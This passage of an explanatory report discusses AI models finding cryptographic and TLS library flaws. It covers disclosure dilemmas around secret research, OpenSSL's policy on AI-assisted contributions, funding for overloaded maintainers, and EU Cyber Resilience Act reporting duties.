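Chrome's announcement does not mention the discoveries, so its date does not prove that P-256 is one of the weak algorithms.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had deployed. For the smallest key size, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and then released the full method with demonstration code. Publishing an equally strong attack on an algorithm in daily use would leave attackers with vulnerable targets for years.

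Secrecy also has drawbacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, describes how the lack of detail fed rumours that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Organisations also have to decide what to migrate first without knowing which algorithms are weak. Mozilla said that nobody had shared the discovery with it. Because of the announcement, other researchers now know that there is something to find. Two teams have already found such weaknesses, so secrecy is likely to work only for a limited time.

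The migration to post-quantum cryptography will add a lot of new code to TLS libraries, which may give agents more implementation flaws to find. wolfSSL's digest flaw affected only builds with certain extra signature schemes, one of which is ML-DSA, a NIST post-quantum standard.

### Rules and money for maintainers

OpenSSL now requires anyone who uses AI for a substantial part of a contribution to declare it and sign an updated licence agreement. Contributors also confirm that they have reviewed and understood the code. The main reasons are legal. In most countries nobody owns the copyright in purely AI-generated work, so a contributor can't license it in the usual way, and a model may reproduce someone else's code. The credits in OpenSSL's advisories suggest that AI models found many of the vulnerabilities it has recently fixed, and OpenSSL has confirmed this.

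The policy applies to fixes, including those from companies such as AISLE, but not to vulnerability reports. It therefore does not reduce the number of reports that OpenSSL's developers have to read.

Money could help maintainers handle these reports. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing, and in August it announced a further $35 million in credits for work such as patching. If each of the 5,087 reports it had sent by November took a maintainer one working day, they would take one person about 23 years. The $4 million would cover that at roughly $170,000 a year, but the recipients also have other work to fund. Credits can pay for a model to check reports and draft fixes, but not for the salary of someone who knows a TLS library well enough to approve those fixes.

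### Legal duties in the European Union

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. These reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not directly to the public. As adopted in 2024, the Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements from 11 December 2027.

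The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and its reporting duties extend to products already on the market. It does not cover volunteers who publish code without any commercial activity. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and do not face fines.

A flaw that an agent has found but nobody has attacked does not trigger the duty to report, even if a researcher has built a working exploit. Attacks on certificate checking may not trigger it either, because the manufacturer may never notice them.

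A duty that starts in December 2027 applies more directly to flaws found by AI. A manufacturer that discovers a flaw in a component, including an open-source library, will have to tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. If a router maker's agent finds a flaw in wolfSSL, for example, the company will no longer be allowed to fix its own copy without telling wolfSSL's maintainers.
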